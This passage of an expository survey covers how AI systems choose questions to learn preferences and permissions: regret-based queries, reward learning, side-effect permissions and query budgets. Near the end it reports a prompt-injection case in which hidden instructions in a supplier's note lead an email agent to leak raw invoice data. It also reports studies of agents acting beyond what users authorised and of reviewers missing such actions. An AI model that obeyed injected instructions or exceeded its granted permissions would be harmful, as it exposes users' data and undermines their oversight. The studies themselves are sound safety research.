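Wilde and colleagues choose questions by what a wrong decision would cost. The robot samples sets of weights and computes the best path for each. Let P be the best path under weights w_P, let Q be the best under w_Q, and let c(P, w) be the cost of P under weights w. Then

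regret(w_P, w_Q) = c(P, w_Q) / c(Q, w_Q)

This is how many times more the person pays if the robot takes P when Q was best. The robot shows the person the pair of paths that maximises

b(w_P) · b(w_Q) · [ regret(w_P, w_Q) + regret(w_Q, w_P) ]

where b is the robot's belief, so a pair scores low if either set of weights is unlikely. Like the current-solution rule, the method does not compute how far each possible answer would reduce regret. It relies on the person rejecting one of two paths that would be very bad for somebody who wanted the other.

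When the features describe rewards instead of costs, Wilde and colleagues use 1 minus the ratio. For the flights, X's regret under r4 is 1 − 0/6 = 1, and Y's under r1 is 1 − 6/10 = 0.4, for a total of 1.4. The pair r1 and r2 scores zero because both lead to X. The assistant therefore asks the traveller to choose between X and Y. Unlike ordinary regret, this measure stays the same when r4's values are halved but changes when a constant is added to them. Adding 10 to both values lowers X's regret under r4 from 1 to 0.375.

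The experiments compared this rule with information gain about the weights in three simulated tasks. "Driver" is the car on the three-lane road, with four features, and "Extended Driver" adds features such as acceleration. In "Mobile", a robot crosses a space with 18 areas that the user wants it to enter or avoid. Each test had ten questions and was repeated 200 times, with simulated users who made more mistakes when two paths were similar.

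In Driver, information gain learned more accurate weights than the regret rule, but the paths were about equally good. The regret rule was ahead between questions 2 and 8, and information gain was slightly ahead at the end. The regret rule did better in the larger tasks. In Extended Driver, its average path error was close to zero by question 8, while information gain made little progress after question 6. In Mobile, both rules learned the weights equally badly, but the regret rule found the best path in nearly every run after five questions, while information gain had an average path error of about 0.15 after eight.

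The regret rule's questions were also easier, because the two paths in each question differ a lot in cost. Simulated users answered correctly with an average probability of 0.94 in Driver, against 0.84 with information gain, and 0.99 in Mobile with either method.

The drawback is that the robot must plan the best path for every set of weights it samples, 200 in the driving tasks, whereas with information gain it could choose from 500,000 pairs of random paths without planning.

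### Asking what separates the best policies

*Information Directed Reward Learning for Reinforcement Learning* (Lindner, Turchetta and colleagues, 2021) illustrates wasted questions with a robot that collects food for someone whose tastes it does not know. The robot can ask for ratings of a cherry, a pear, an apple and some corn, but it can make only four moves. Only two routes could be best, and both pick up the cherry while neither reaches the pear. The robot therefore needs to ask only about the apple and the corn, which takes two questions instead of four.

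An obvious way to formalise this is to maximise information about which policy is best. Lindner and colleagues reject it for two reasons. The AI would have to track a probability for every possible policy, and it would spend questions on separating policies that are almost equally good. Their method works with the difference in total reward between two policies. Let G(π) be the AI's uncertain estimate of the total reward of π. Each question takes two steps:

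1. Choose the two candidate policies π₁ and π₂ for which the entropy of G(π₁) − G(π₂) is highest.
2. Choose the question whose answer gives the most information about G(π₁) − G(π₂).

To get the candidates, the AI repeatedly draws a reward function from its belief and computes the best policy for it, a technique called Thompson sampling. If the belief about rewards is Gaussian, the AI can then compare variances to pick the two policies whose difference in reward varies most and the question that should leave the least variance in that difference. In the flight example, the difference between X and Y is 4 points with probability 75% and −6 with probability 25%, a variance of 18.75. The night question reduces this variance to zero, while the layover question leaves 16.7 on average.

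The method works with ratings as well as comparisons, whereas Wilde and colleagues' rule needs comparisons of whole paths. Using only simulated answers, Lindner and colleagues compared it with choosing questions at random, by information gain about the reward, and by three other rules, where those applied. The method found better policies with fewer questions in small grid worlds, but had only a small advantage over information gain in the Driver task.

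The largest gains came in a corridor task, where a simulated swimming or four-legged robot had to move forward and stop at a goal. The AI could ask for 20 ratings of short clips. The table gives the regret of the resulting policy.

| How the AI chose questions | Swimming robot | Four-legged robot |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 11.8 | 15 |
| Information gain about the reward | 13.3 | 17.2 |
| Lindner and colleagues, candidates updated 20 times | 2.4 | 2.2 |
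| Lindner and colleagues, candidates updated once | 7.6 | 12 |

Choosing questions by information gain did no better than choosing them at random, because it spread the questions over the whole corridor. The new method began with clips near the start of the corridor and moved further along as its policy improved. Its estimate of the reward function was not necessarily more accurate overall.

It was much slower, however. A run in the corridor took about 40 hours, compared with two or three for the other rules. Updating the candidates only once cut this to between 10 and 20 hours. A version with neural networks, which learned standard simulated-robot tasks from 1,400 comparisons, took about 80 hours instead of 20. It learned faster on average, but did worse than random questions in a few of the eight tasks.

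### Letting the designer define equivalence

Both of these methods have to plan for many possible objectives, and both aim at the best policy for one task. Ellis, Ghosal and colleagues, in *A Generalized Acquisition Function for Preference-based Reward Learning* (2024), remove these restrictions by letting the designer supply a function f(r, r′) that is high when two reward functions agree in whatever way matters. Ideally, the AI would maximise f between its estimate and the right objective, but it does not know the right objective. Instead, it imagines drawing two reward functions from its belief after the answer and treating one of them as right. It asks the question that should make the two agree most:

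score(q) = Σ P(a) · E[ f(r, r′) ], summing over the answers a, with r and r′ drawn from b_a

Drawing new samples for every possible answer to every possible question would be slow. Bayes' rule allows the same score to be computed from the current belief b:

score(q) = Σ E[ P(a | r) · P(a | r′) · f(r, r′) ] / P(a), with r and r′ drawn from b

One set of samples is then enough to compare all the questions, and no planning is necessary.

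Suppose the designer of the flight assistant sets f to 0 if two objectives lead to the same booking and to −1 if they do not. Two objectives drawn from the initial belief lead to different bookings 37.5% of the time. This falls to zero after the night question and to a third after the layover question. If f is instead the logarithm of the probability that the updated belief assigns to r, the result is information gain about the weights.

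Ellis and colleagues try three versions of f:

- The first checks whether each reward function predicts the choices that the other would lead to.
- The second uses EPIC, a distance that ignores differences between rewards that never change the best policy.
- The third compares how likely somebody would be to pick each of a set of options under each reward function, using the usual formula for noisy choices.

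The designer can take the test options from the setting where the AI will work, even if the person answers questions about a different one. Three experiments each involve such a change of setting. In the first, an artificial task with 15 features, ten have a different distribution in the target setting. In the second, a robot learns where to hold a spoon for a patient by asking about one model of arm, and the learned reward is for another model. In the third, the AI learns writing preferences from comments on a Reddit forum for veterinary questions and applies them to a philosophy forum. The simulated people answered about 95% of the questions correctly.

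The new rules beat information gain about the weights in all three experiments, by up to 85%. But Ellis and colleagues scored the learned rewards with the same measures of agreement that the rules maximise, so the results show that the rewards matched the true ones better in the target setting, but not how much a robot would lose by planning with them. The method also requires a good sample of the target setting in advance.

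If agreement never falls as answers come in, and each question adds less the more the AI has already asked, choosing one question at a time achieves at least 63% of the best possible improvement. Ellis and colleagues note that the usual scoring rules do not meet these conditions. For example, the questions about night flights and the distant airport violate the second condition because they had value only together.

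### When the task changes

The layover question can still matter for a later trip. Suppose the next trip offers two day flights, a nonstop for $140 and one with a layover for $80, and that r2's layover penalty is 10. The nonstop is worth 6 points under every candidate objective, while the cheaper flight is worth 2 if r2 is right and 12 otherwise. For that trip, asking about layovers is worth 1 point and asking about night flights is worth nothing. If she will make two such trips and the assistant can ask only one question, it should ask about layovers now, because that is worth 2 points in total and asking about night flights is worth 1.5.

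Lindner and colleagues concede that their method may not be the best for learning a reward that has to work in other environments. They suggest aiming for policies that do well across a range of environments, but do not test this in their experiments.

Wilde and colleagues also tested whether good behaviour in training predicts good behaviour in new scenes better than accurate weights do. They made 200 estimates of the weights of each of 40 simulated users, then moved the other car to five new starting positions. Path error in the original scene had a correlation of 0.92 with path error in the new scenes, while error in the weights had a correlation of only 0.28. In Extended Driver the figures were 0.80 and 0.27. In Mobile, neither error predicted the error in new scenes, because the features there are local. How a user feels about the areas along one route reveals little about how they feel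 about the areas along another. Layovers are local in the same way, since they don't affect a choice between two nonstop flights.

The difference between learning the objective and learning what to do depends on how much of the environment the AI will use. Bajgar and colleagues studied an AI that chooses the situation in which a simulated expert shows what to do. One of their rules maximises information about the reward, while the other maximises information about whether the AI's current choice in each situation is right, nearly right or clearly wrong. On a 10-by-10 grid with only two possible starting squares, the second rule reached zero regret within 50 questions and did much better than the first, but only when it gave more weight to squares the AI was likely to visit. On an 8-by-8 grid where the AI could start anywhere, the two rules did about equally well both at learning the reward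 and at finding a good policy. So if the AI will face enough different situations, there may be little difference between the two goals.

Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, measured transfer directly. Their AI chooses the environment in which the expert demonstrates, much as active inverse reward design benefits from asking in new environments. It prefers environments that would reveal parts of the reward that matter there and are still unclear from earlier demonstrations. An earlier method instead chooses the environment where the current estimate is likely to perform worst, which is closer to the regret rules above. The researchers gave each method 100 demonstrations from a set of ten small artificial environments, then measured its worst loss over 1,000 new environments.

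| How the AI chose environments | All ten very different | Some similar, some very different |
|---|---|---|
| Information about the reward (Villin and colleagues) | 2.86 | 12.63 |
| Where the current estimate should do worst | 3.32 | 16.52 |
| Each environment in turn | 3.15 | 19.59 |
| One environment throughout | 18.18 | 24.36 |

The figures are losses multiplied by 100. Aiming for information gave lower losses than aiming for poor performance in both cases, which supports the objection to rules that look only at current decisions. The margin was small when all ten environments were very different from one another, because any reasonable mix of them then reveals most of the reward.

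In a second test, with 100 random mazes, the AI needed 20 demonstrations to match the performance that an AI taking the mazes in turn reached with 100. The AI that chose its own mazes often picked ones where no goal could be reached. The expert then wandered at random, which showed that all the squares she could reach were equally good. These were small tasks with simulated experts, and the rewards were linear in known features.

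Villin and colleagues also prove a limit on transfer. More demonstrations reduce only part of the loss in a new environment. The rest comes from aspects of the reward that no available environment reveals. If every flight on offer is nonstop, the assistant cannot learn what the traveller thinks of layovers by watching her choose. It would have to ask her about a flight that isn't on offer. The answer isn't needed to choose among the current flights, but it can help with later trips.

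A middle course is to aim for good decisions over a whole class of situations. Bergerault, Kone and Ramponi (2026), in *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games*, do this for rangers planning patrols against poachers. They prove that watching poachers respond to one fixed patrol can leave rangers unable to find a good one, no matter how long they watch. Their algorithm varies the patrols to learn what the rangers need for planning, even if the poachers' exact reward stays unknown. On a simulated anti-poaching task, it roughly matched or beat every alternative, including some that were given the equilibrium between the two sides.

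Even within one task, questions can be too narrow. Merker and colleagues aim questions at the features that a person taught badly in their demonstrations. In simulation, this improved results by 13% on average after five questions, compared with choosing questions by ordinary information gain. They also tried telling the person to attend only to those features. When only one feature was unclear, results peaked after a few questions and then declined, because the answers no longer showed how to balance that feature against the others. One of the 12 people in their user study was unsure how much to prioritise the named feature over the rest.

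Information gain about the reward is still the usual way to choose questions when the learned reward has to serve many purposes. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026) compares three rules for scoring questions when a neural network represents the reward. Only information gain did at least as well as random questions with all five learning methods.

Whatever the rule, several objectives usually remain when the questions stop, and they may turn out not to be equivalent in a new task. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, measure how much performance this ambiguity can lose in a given use, and choose whatever does best under the worst remaining reward function. Suppose the traveller has said she does not mind night flights, which leaves r1, r2 and r3. For the next trip, the flight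 with the layover could be worth as little as 2 and the nonstop is always worth 6, so this approach books the nonstop, which loses her 6 points if r1 or r3 is right. Minimax regret would book the layover instead, which loses her 4 points if r2 is right. Asking about layovers before the second booking avoids both losses.

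## Asking permission for side effects

A robot can know exactly what its user wants done and still not know what it may disturb while doing it. Zhang and colleagues study this problem using the household robot from the first section, which must reach a switch without knowing whether its user minds dirty carpets, moved boxes or open doors. Experimenting would be a poor way to find out. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (2024) points out that trial and error works only when no single mistake does irreparable harm, and recommends giving the AI a supervisor to ask.

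### Free, locked and unknown features

Zhang and colleagues call a feature of the house free if the robot may change it, locked if it must not, and unknown if the user has not said. Each way of dividing the unknown features into free and locked ones is a candidate objective. If one carpet, three boxes and three doors are unknown, there are 2⁷ = 128 candidates. All 128 assign the same value to reaching the switch quickly and differ only in which changes carry an effectively unlimited penalty.

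Maximin is easy to apply to such a set. Any plan that changes an unknown feature is disastrous under some candidate objective, so the plan with the best worst case is the quickest one that changes no unknown feature. Zhang and colleagues compute it with a linear program over visitation frequencies, which Regan and Boutilier also use to describe policies. The program sets the frequency to zero for every state in which a locked or unknown feature differs from its starting value.

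### Which features could ever matter

The robot has four routes worth considering. The quickest crosses the carpet. On the next quickest, the robot goes through an open door, moves box 1 and opens a second door. On the third, it moves box 2 instead of box 1, and on the slowest, it goes around the boxes but still opens the second door. Zhang and colleagues call these dominating policies, because each is the best plan for at least one way of dividing the unknown features into those the robot may change and those it may not. The robot would never touch the third box or the third door, whatever the user allowed, so it has no reason to ask about them.

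Planning for all 128 divisions would find these routes, but the algorithm DomPolicies needs only five plans:

1. With nothing locked, the best plan crosses the carpet.
2. With the carpet locked, it moves box 1 and opens the door.
3. With the carpet and box 1 locked, it moves box 2 and opens the door.
4. With the carpet and both boxes locked, it only opens the door.
5. With the carpet and the door locked, no route exists.

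Together, these plans change four features, which could be locked in 16 combinations. The other 11 combinations need no planning. For example, the best plan with only the carpet locked does not move box 2, so it is still the best plan when box 2 is locked too.

Similar reasoning shows that the list contains the best plan for every set of locked features. Any such set can be divided into the features that some plan on the list changes and those that none does. The list contains the best plan for the first group, and that plan does not change the second group, so it is also the best plan for the whole set. In the worst case the work still doubles with each additional relevant feature, but irrelevant ones add little.

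### One interruption about k features

Zhang and colleagues then suppose that the robot already has a safe plan and may interrupt the user once to look for a better one. It asks about k features, and the user says of each whether the robot may change it. Afterwards the robot can use only the permissions that it asked for and received. Let q be the features in the question and C the features that the user would in fact allow:

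u(q, C) = the value of the best plan that changes no unknown features except those in both q and C

MR(q) = max over q′ and C of [u(q′, C) − u(q, C)], where q′ is any other question about k features

The robot asks the question with the smallest maximum regret (MR). MR compares a question with the best question of the same size, so a question does not score badly for missing a plan that needs more permissions than any k-feature question could obtain. The regret in earlier sections instead compared a policy with the best policy under the same objective.

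Suppose the flight assistant knows how the traveller values money but not whether she accepts night flights, layovers or a small baggage allowance. Two more flights are on sale.

| Flight | Permissions it needs | Value |
|---|---|---|
| $90, overnight with a layover | night, layover | 11 |
| X, $100, overnight | night | 10 |
| $110, by day, small baggage allowance | baggage | 9 |
| Y, $140, by day | none | 6 |

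The assistant may ask about two of the three. If it asks about night flights and layovers, the worst case is a traveller who would have allowed only the small baggage allowance. The assistant books Y and misses the $110 flight, a loss of 3. If it asks about night flights and baggage, the worst case is missing the $90 flight when it could have booked X, a loss of 1. Asking about layovers and baggage risks a loss of 5. The assistant should therefore ask about night flights and baggage.

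To find these figures, we only had to consider flights that need at most two permissions and, for each flight, a traveller who allows exactly what it needs. Zhang and colleagues prove that this shortcut is valid in general. They also give two theorems that reduce the number of questions the robot has to compare.

The first identifies a sufficient set of features. For each question there is a plan that makes it look worst, such as the $110 flight for the question about night flights and layovers. A set is sufficient if, for every k-feature question drawn from it, that plan changes only features in the set. The set then contains a best question, and the robot can ignore all other features. Suppose the robot can ask about two carpets and has many routes, each crossing one carpet, with carpet 1 on the shortest route, carpet 2 on the next shortest, and so on. Any pair without carpet 1 looks worst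 against the route over carpet 1, any pair with carpet 1 but not carpet 2 looks worst against the route over carpet 2, and the pair of carpets 1 and 2 looks worst against the route over carpet 3. Carpets 1, 2 and 3 are therefore a sufficient set, even if there are a hundred more.

The second theorem lets the robot rule out individual questions. If a question's maximum regret (MR) occurs against a certain plan, another question can have a smaller MR only if it asks for some permission that the plan needs and the first question left out. For example, once the robot has checked the pair of carpets 3 and 4, it can discard every other pair without carpet 1. Neither theorem always helps, and in one layout that Zhang and colleagues describe, the robot must evaluate every pair.

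### Where a greedy rule goes wrong

The obvious alternative is the chain of adversaries, Viappiani and Boutilier's shortcut for building a shortlist one option at a time. When adapted to permissions, this greedy method picks the plan that would improve most on the current one, adds the features that plan needs to the question, and repeats until the question reaches its size limit. The $90 flight improves on Y by 5 points, more than any other, and needs two permissions. The method therefore selects night flights and layovers for the question, which risks a loss of 3 instead of 1. Permission for a layover is worth only one more point if the user accepts night flights, whereas permission for less baggage gives the AI an alternative if she refuses them. Zhang and colleagues show the same mistake in an example with three carpets. The best route crosses carpets 1 and 2, so the method selects those,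 but the best question is about carpets 1 and 3.

The experiment compared the methods on a 6-by-6 grid with 10 carpets in random places, over 1,500 trials. The robot started at the bottom left, could move only up, right or diagonally up and right, and had to reach a switch at the top right. Crossing a carpet carried no penalty and crossing any other square carried a random penalty between 0 and 1, so the robot generally preferred the carpets. The left column and top row had no carpets, which guaranteed a safe route.

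The search with both theorems always found a question as good as the one exhaustive search found, and its computation time grew much more slowly with k. The greedy rule often did as well when k was small, then fell behind. When the robot could ask about nearly all the features, every method, even random choice, chose good questions. The gap between the methods was widest when the robot could ask about 4 of 10 relevant carpets.

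Zhang and colleagues also scored the questions by expected regret, giving each carpet the same probability of being free. When that probability was very low, the choice of question mattered little. When it was close to 1, the greedy rule caught up because its optimistic assumptions were usually correct. Between these extremes, the minimax question also had lower expected regret, even though the method does not use the probabilities.

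### Why a poor question is safe

Finding every dominating policy can take too long in a large house, so the robot may have to approximate. This cannot make it unsafe, because the search decides only what to ask. The robot plans its route after the answers, using only the permissions it has received. An approximate search may lead it to interrupt the human with a useless question, but it then takes the safe route it already had. If it had none, it can keep asking until it has covered every unknown feature, and by then it will have found a safe route if there is one.

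The final planning step has no such protection. Zhang and colleagues warn that approximate planning methods may not guarantee safety, so the robot must still enforce the constraints exactly. It must also correctly predict what its actions will change. Their robot has a complete model of its environment, which few real robots have.

### When no safe plan is known

The one-interruption method needs a safe plan to improve on. *Querying to Find a Safe Policy Under Uncertain Safety Constraints* (Zhang, Durfee and Singh, 2020) covers the case where the robot starts without one. The robot asks about one feature at a time until it finds a safe way to reach its goal or proves that there isn't one, in which case it tells the user. It tries to ask as few questions as possible on average, so it needs a probability that each feature is free.

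Suppose two routes to the switch both go through a closed door, after which one moves a box and the other crosses a carpet. No safe route exists if each route contains at least one locked feature. To prove that a safe route exists, the robot can use blocking sets, the minimal groups of features that would close every route if they were all locked. Here they are the door alone, and the box and carpet together. A safe route exists if each blocking set contains a free feature. Proving either outcome is therefore a version of set cover, the problem of finding the fewest items that include at least one from every group on a list.

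The first heuristic scores each feature by its expected progress on both problems:

score = P(free) × share of the remaining blocking sets that contain it + P(locked) × share of the remaining routes that contain it

If the door is free with probability 0.5, and the box and carpet with probability 0.6 each, the door scores 0.5 × ½ + 0.5 × 1 = 0.75, and the box and carpet score 0.5 each. The robot therefore asks about the door first and needs 1.7 questions on average, the fewest possible. A robot that instead tries to confirm the route most likely to be safe, starting with the feature most likely to be free, asks about the box or the carpet first and needs 2.24 questions on average.

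This score can mislead when one outcome is much more likely than the other. If the door is free with probability 0.9, and the box and carpet with probability 0.1 each, there is probably no safe route. The quickest way to prove this is to ask about the box and the carpet, but the first heuristic still starts with the door and needs 2.71 questions on average. The second heuristic estimates how many questions remain, weighting each outcome by its probability. It starts with the box and needs 2.09 questions on average.

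In simulations on a 6-by-6 grid with 5 walls and 10 to 14 carpets, both heuristics asked almost as few questions as the optimal strategy. With 14 carpets, computing the optimal strategy took about 41 seconds per question, far longer than either heuristic. The second heuristic came closer to the optimum but took slightly more computation. Simpler rules did about as well only when most carpets were likely to be free or most were likely to be locked. On a 10-by-10 grid with 40 carpets and 20 walls, the researchers let the robot list routes and blocking sets for only five seconds, and the methods ranked in a similar order.

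Which features the robot should ask about depends on which of the two problems it has. If Y sells out, the flight assistant has no safe booking. Asking about layovers cannot help it find one, because a traveller who allows the $90 flight also allows X. It should ask about night flights and baggage instead, and if she refuses both, tell her that it cannot book anything.

### Permissions that are not absolute

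Both methods assume that a feature is either free or locked, whatever the alternative costs. Suppose the traveller's overnight penalty is 2 points, or $20, and X is worth 8 to her and Y is worth 6. If the assistant asks "May the flight be overnight?", she may say no because she would rather sleep at home. The assistant then spends $40 to spare her $20 worth of discomfort, and it would do the same if the day flight cost $1,000. Asking how much she would pay to avoid flying overnight prevents this, but that question is harder to answer.

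*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), based on interviews with software practitioners and a survey, reports that they care whether an action matches what they wanted and whether they can undo it, as well as whether they have allowed it. Zhang and colleagues' 2018 paper partly accounts for undoing actions. A door may be revertible, meaning the robot may open it but must close it before finishing. In their tests, the greedy rule produced two questions about the same door, whether it was locked and whether it was revertible. The minimax question was whether the door and the carpet were locked. Closing the door takes only one more step, so permission to leave it open is worth little.

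Sometimes the robot cannot reach its goal without side effects. According to *Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems* (2020), how far it should then go out of its way to limit them depends on how much the user will tolerate. In *Adaptive Querying for Reward Learning from Human Feedback* (2024), Anand and Saisubramanian replace the two categories with degrees of harm. Breaking a vase on a carpet is mild and carries a penalty of 5, while breaking one on a hard floor is severe and carries a penalty of 10. The robot can then weigh the damage against the length of the route.

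It also chooses how to ask, for example by requesting approval of an action or a demonstration of a safe one, according to how informative each form has been, how much effort it takes and how likely the user is to respond. In four simulated tasks, this reduced harm at least as much as the alternatives. It did not always balance reducing harm against route cost well. In the vase task its routes had an average cost of 63, compared with 36 for a robot that ignored side effects and 54 for one that knew every penalty. It also loses some safety by initially assuming that its actions do no harm, the opposite of Zhang and colleagues' default.

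### Permissions that depend on one another

The other assumption is that permission for one feature reveals nothing about permission for any other. If the user treats all boxes alike, one question about boxes is enough. Zhang and colleagues suggest grouping features when the robot can be sure of such a link. Anand and Saisubramanian's robot guesses such links by training a classifier on past answers and applying it to similar situations.

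In *Provable Safe Reinforcement Learning with Binary Feedback*, Bennett, Misra and Kallus (2022) generalise from the user's answers while still guaranteeing safety. Their AI starts with a class of possible safety rules and drops those that contradict the user's yes-or-no answers. It takes an action only if the action is safe under every remaining rule, and asks only about actions that are safe under some remaining rules but not others. For example, if every rule in the class is a minimum distance from the stairs, and a cleaning robot learns that it may pass a metre from them but not 20 centimetres, it stays at least a metre away until the user approves a shorter distance. The AI never acts unsafely, even while learning, provided that the right rule is in the class and that the AI knows one safe policy to begin with, such as standing still.

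Dependence can also make a safe-looking plan unsafe. The traveller might accept a night flight or a layover, but not a night in an airport between two flights. If the assistant asks about the two features separately and the traveller agrees to each, it books the $90 flight, which has both.

*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes the same problem in AI agents that use email and files. A user asks an agent to send an auditor only the summary totals of some invoices. Hidden instructions in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into a file, and it then asks to send that file to the auditor. The user has approved the recipient and the sending of files, so nothing in the request looks wrong.

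In one experiment, 80 volunteers each reviewed 12 requests from an AI agent, half of them unsafe. With an ordinary approval prompt, people approved 55.0% of the unsafe requests. Adding the original instruction and a log of the agent's steps reduced this to 32.5%, and combining the relevant steps into one statement of the consequence reduced it to 24.2%. The second reduction is uncertain (the adjusted estimate was 7.9 points, and its interval included zero), so most of the demonstrated benefit came from showing people more information. The fuller screens also took about twice as long to read, and people approved slightly fewer harmless requests.

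### How AI agents ask for permission

Some deployed agents start from the same cautious default as Zhang and colleagues' robot. Claude Code, a programming agent, has an automatic mode in which a second model reviews risky actions. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, the reviewer treats anything the agent chooses on its own as unauthorised until the user says otherwise. For example, a request to clean up old branches of a code project does not allow the agent to delete the copies on a shared server. The reviewer still let through 17% of 52 real actions that went beyond what users wanted. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, it identified the danger but wrongly counted something the user had said as permission for the action. This ambiguity does not arise with a free feature, because the user has answered a question about that exact feature.

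Agents do much better with explicit rules than with implied ones. In *DelegationBench*, Pochampally (2026) tested ten language models on tasks such as clearing out a downloads folder. When the instruction was ambiguous, all ten asked the user less often when they carried out the task than when they judged a proposed action. One model asked in 47.5% of its judgments but in only 4.2% of the tasks it carried out. When three of the models worked from written rules about when to ask, their balanced accuracy was at least 97%. Making an action irreversible reduced how often the models went ahead by 17 to 63 percentage points, depending on the model.

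The robot in the 2018 paper plans first and then asks about a few features together, whereas commercial agents mostly ask about actions as they come up. Michael and Roesner (2026), in *How Agents Ask for Permission*, examined 21 proposed permission systems and five commercial agents. They found that the commercial agents tended either to prompt constantly or to rely on automatic review that users can see little of. One proposed system is closer to Zhang and colleagues' approach and uses an integer program to find the smallest set of privileges a task needs.

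People tire of frequent permission prompts. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of them. In its study, 1,053 paid testers each saw one prompt replaced by a clearly dangerous command, and only 13.6% rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic's automatic reviewer blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers worked in an artificial environment with nothing of their own at risk, which may have made them less careful.

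A standing rule settles many requests at once. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) tested such rules with 113 people who were not software professionals. One group chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action, such as spending money or deleting something. These settings correspond closely to free, unknown and locked. The group then supervised an agent through 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had requested. The rules cut prompts from 18 to about 11, but the share of the seven overreaching actions that this group blocked was 20 percentage points lower than among people who approved every action individually.

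The participants had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which left most features unknown and most decisions for later. Under the rules, 148 excessive actions went through, 133 of them because the participant approved them when asked.

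## Choosing questions when only a few can be asked

Someone booking a flight may answer two or three questions before losing patience. An assistant therefore usually has a query budget, which limits the number of questions or the time they take.

### What k answers can separate

A series of k yes-or-no answers has at most 2ᵏ possible outcomes. The assistant makes one decision for each outcome, so it can reach at most 2ᵏ different decisions, however it chooses the questions. Ten answers, for example, allow at most 1,024 decisions. If the person picks one of m options each time, the limit is mᵏ.

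This limit applies to the number of decisions the AI has to tell apart, which is often much smaller than the number of objectives. In *Active Preference-Based Gaussian Process Regression for Reward Learning and Optimization*, Bıyık, Huynh and colleagues (2023) teach a robot arm a variant of mini-golf with eight targets of different worth. Eight targets have 40,320 possible rankings, so learning the full ranking takes at least 16 yes-or-no answers. Finding the best target could take as few as three, if each answer halves the remaining targets, as the answer to "Is your favourite among these four?" does. Comparing targets two at a time rules out only one per answer, so it takes seven comparisons to find the favourite.

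In simulations with very little data, a version of the method that looked only for the best behaviour came closest to finding it. The version that learned the whole reward function took much longer to compute and did better, if at all, only after many questions.

In the rental-car problem, 36 answers could in principle single out the right car, even if each of the 62 billion cars were the best one for some customer. The current-solution rule took about 160 answers to bring regret almost to zero, partly because each of its questions concerned only one unknown value.

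The same counting gives a lower bound on worst-case regret. After k yes-or-no answers, the assistant books one of at most 2ᵏ options. The traveller can't do better than if she had seen those options as a shortlist and chosen for herself, so no set of k questions can leave less worst-case regret than the best shortlist of 2ᵏ options. With flights X, Y and Z, the best pair was Y and Z, with a regret of 4, so any single question leaves a worst-case regret of at least 4. Two questions can reduce it to zero because they allow up to four different decisions, enough to cover all three flights.

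### Planning the whole conversation

Myopic selection is optimal when only one question is left. When more remain, it can choose badly, as it did with the questions about night flights and the distant airport.

*A POMDP Formulation of Preference Elicitation Problems*, which Boutilier published in 2002, treats the whole conversation as one planning problem. A POMDP, or partially observable Markov decision process, is a standard model of acting without seeing the true state of things. Here the hidden state is the person's objective, which never changes. The system can ask a question, which costs c(q) and updates its belief, or make a decision, which ends the conversation. Leaving out a discount for delay, the value of holding belief b is

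V(b) = the larger of EU\*(b) and max over q of [ Σ P(a) · V(b_a) − c(q) ]

EU\*(b) is the expected value of deciding now, and b_a is the belief after answer a. Myopic selection uses the same formula with EU\* in place of V on the right-hand side, so it leaves out the value that later questions could add.

Boutilier's example has seven outcomes. Six form a ring, and the user values two neighbouring ones at about 0.95 each and the other four at about 0.05 each. The system doesn't know which pair she prefers. The seventh, a safe outcome, is worth about 0.75 to her. Six of the seven available decisions are gambles, each giving one of two neighbouring outcomes with equal probability, and the other gives the safe outcome for certain.

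Without any answers, a gamble is worth 0.35 on average, so the system takes the safe outcome. Suppose it asks whether she loves outcome 6. If she does, two pairs are still possible and the best gamble is worth 0.725, slightly less than the safe outcome. If she doesn't, four pairs are still possible and the best gamble is worth 0.5. No answer to this or any other single question changes the decision, so a myopic system asks nothing.

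But if she makes no mistakes, two or three questions always identify the pair, with an average of 2.7. Boutilier subtracts 0.02 per question, so the questions reduce the total by about 0.05 while raising the value of the decision by 0.2. His planner found such sequences. In one, it asked about outcomes 6, 4 and 3 and then chose the first gamble.

Choosing the best question is hard to compute because there is a continuum of possible objectives and of possible questions. Boutilier trained an approximate value function in advance. For a problem with four outcomes and six decisions, training took over three hours on a computer of the time, and the system could then choose a question in a few hundredths of a second. The approximation was crude, and the system often got stuck in loops or asked nonsensical questions.

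Exact planning is easier when the system can ask only a few questions, since it never needs to look further ahead than the number of questions it has left. With 100 possible yes-or-no questions, looking one step ahead means evaluating 200 beliefs, two steps 40,000 and three steps 8 million. Looking two steps ahead is enough to escape the traps in the ring example and the example with the night flights and the airport.

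### When one question at a time is good enough

Myopic selection, also called greedy selection, comes with a guarantee if questions have diminishing returns. Let F(A) be the worth of having asked the set of questions A. F is submodular if a question never adds more to a larger set than to a smaller one inside it:

F(A ∪ {q}) − F(A) ≥ F(B ∪ {q}) − F(B), whenever A is part of B and q is not in B

Suppose also that extra questions never lower F, and that F starts at zero. Let F\* be the value of the best k questions together. If the questions asked so far have value F, adding all of the best k would raise the total by at least F\* − F. Because returns diminish, at least one of those k would add at least (F\* − F)/k by itself, and the greedy choice adds at least as much. Each step therefore closes at least 1/k of the remaining gap, and after k steps the gap is at most (1 − 1/k)ᵏ of F\*. Greedy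 selection achieves at least 75% of F\* with two questions, 70% with three, and 63% (1 − 1/e) with any number.

Choosing questions greedily, one at a time, can yield less information than the best sequence, but asking more questions makes up most of the difference. *Asking Easy Questions* (Bıyık, Palan and colleagues, 2019) applies this result to information gain. Three times as many greedily chosen questions are at least 95% as informative as the best sequence of the original length.

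This argument treats the questions as a fixed set, but an assistant chooses its second question after hearing the first answer. *Adaptive Submodularity* (Golovin and Krause, 2010) extends the condition to this case by requiring that the expected gain from a question never rise as answers come in, whatever those answers are. If that holds, asking greedily achieves at least 63% of what the best adaptive plan of the same length would.

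If people answer correctly, one score that meets the condition is the total probability of the candidates that an answer rules out. When the candidates that imply a "yes" have total probability a and those that imply a "no" have b, the question removes 2ab/(a + b) on average. Answers to other questions can only lower a and b, so they cannot raise this average.

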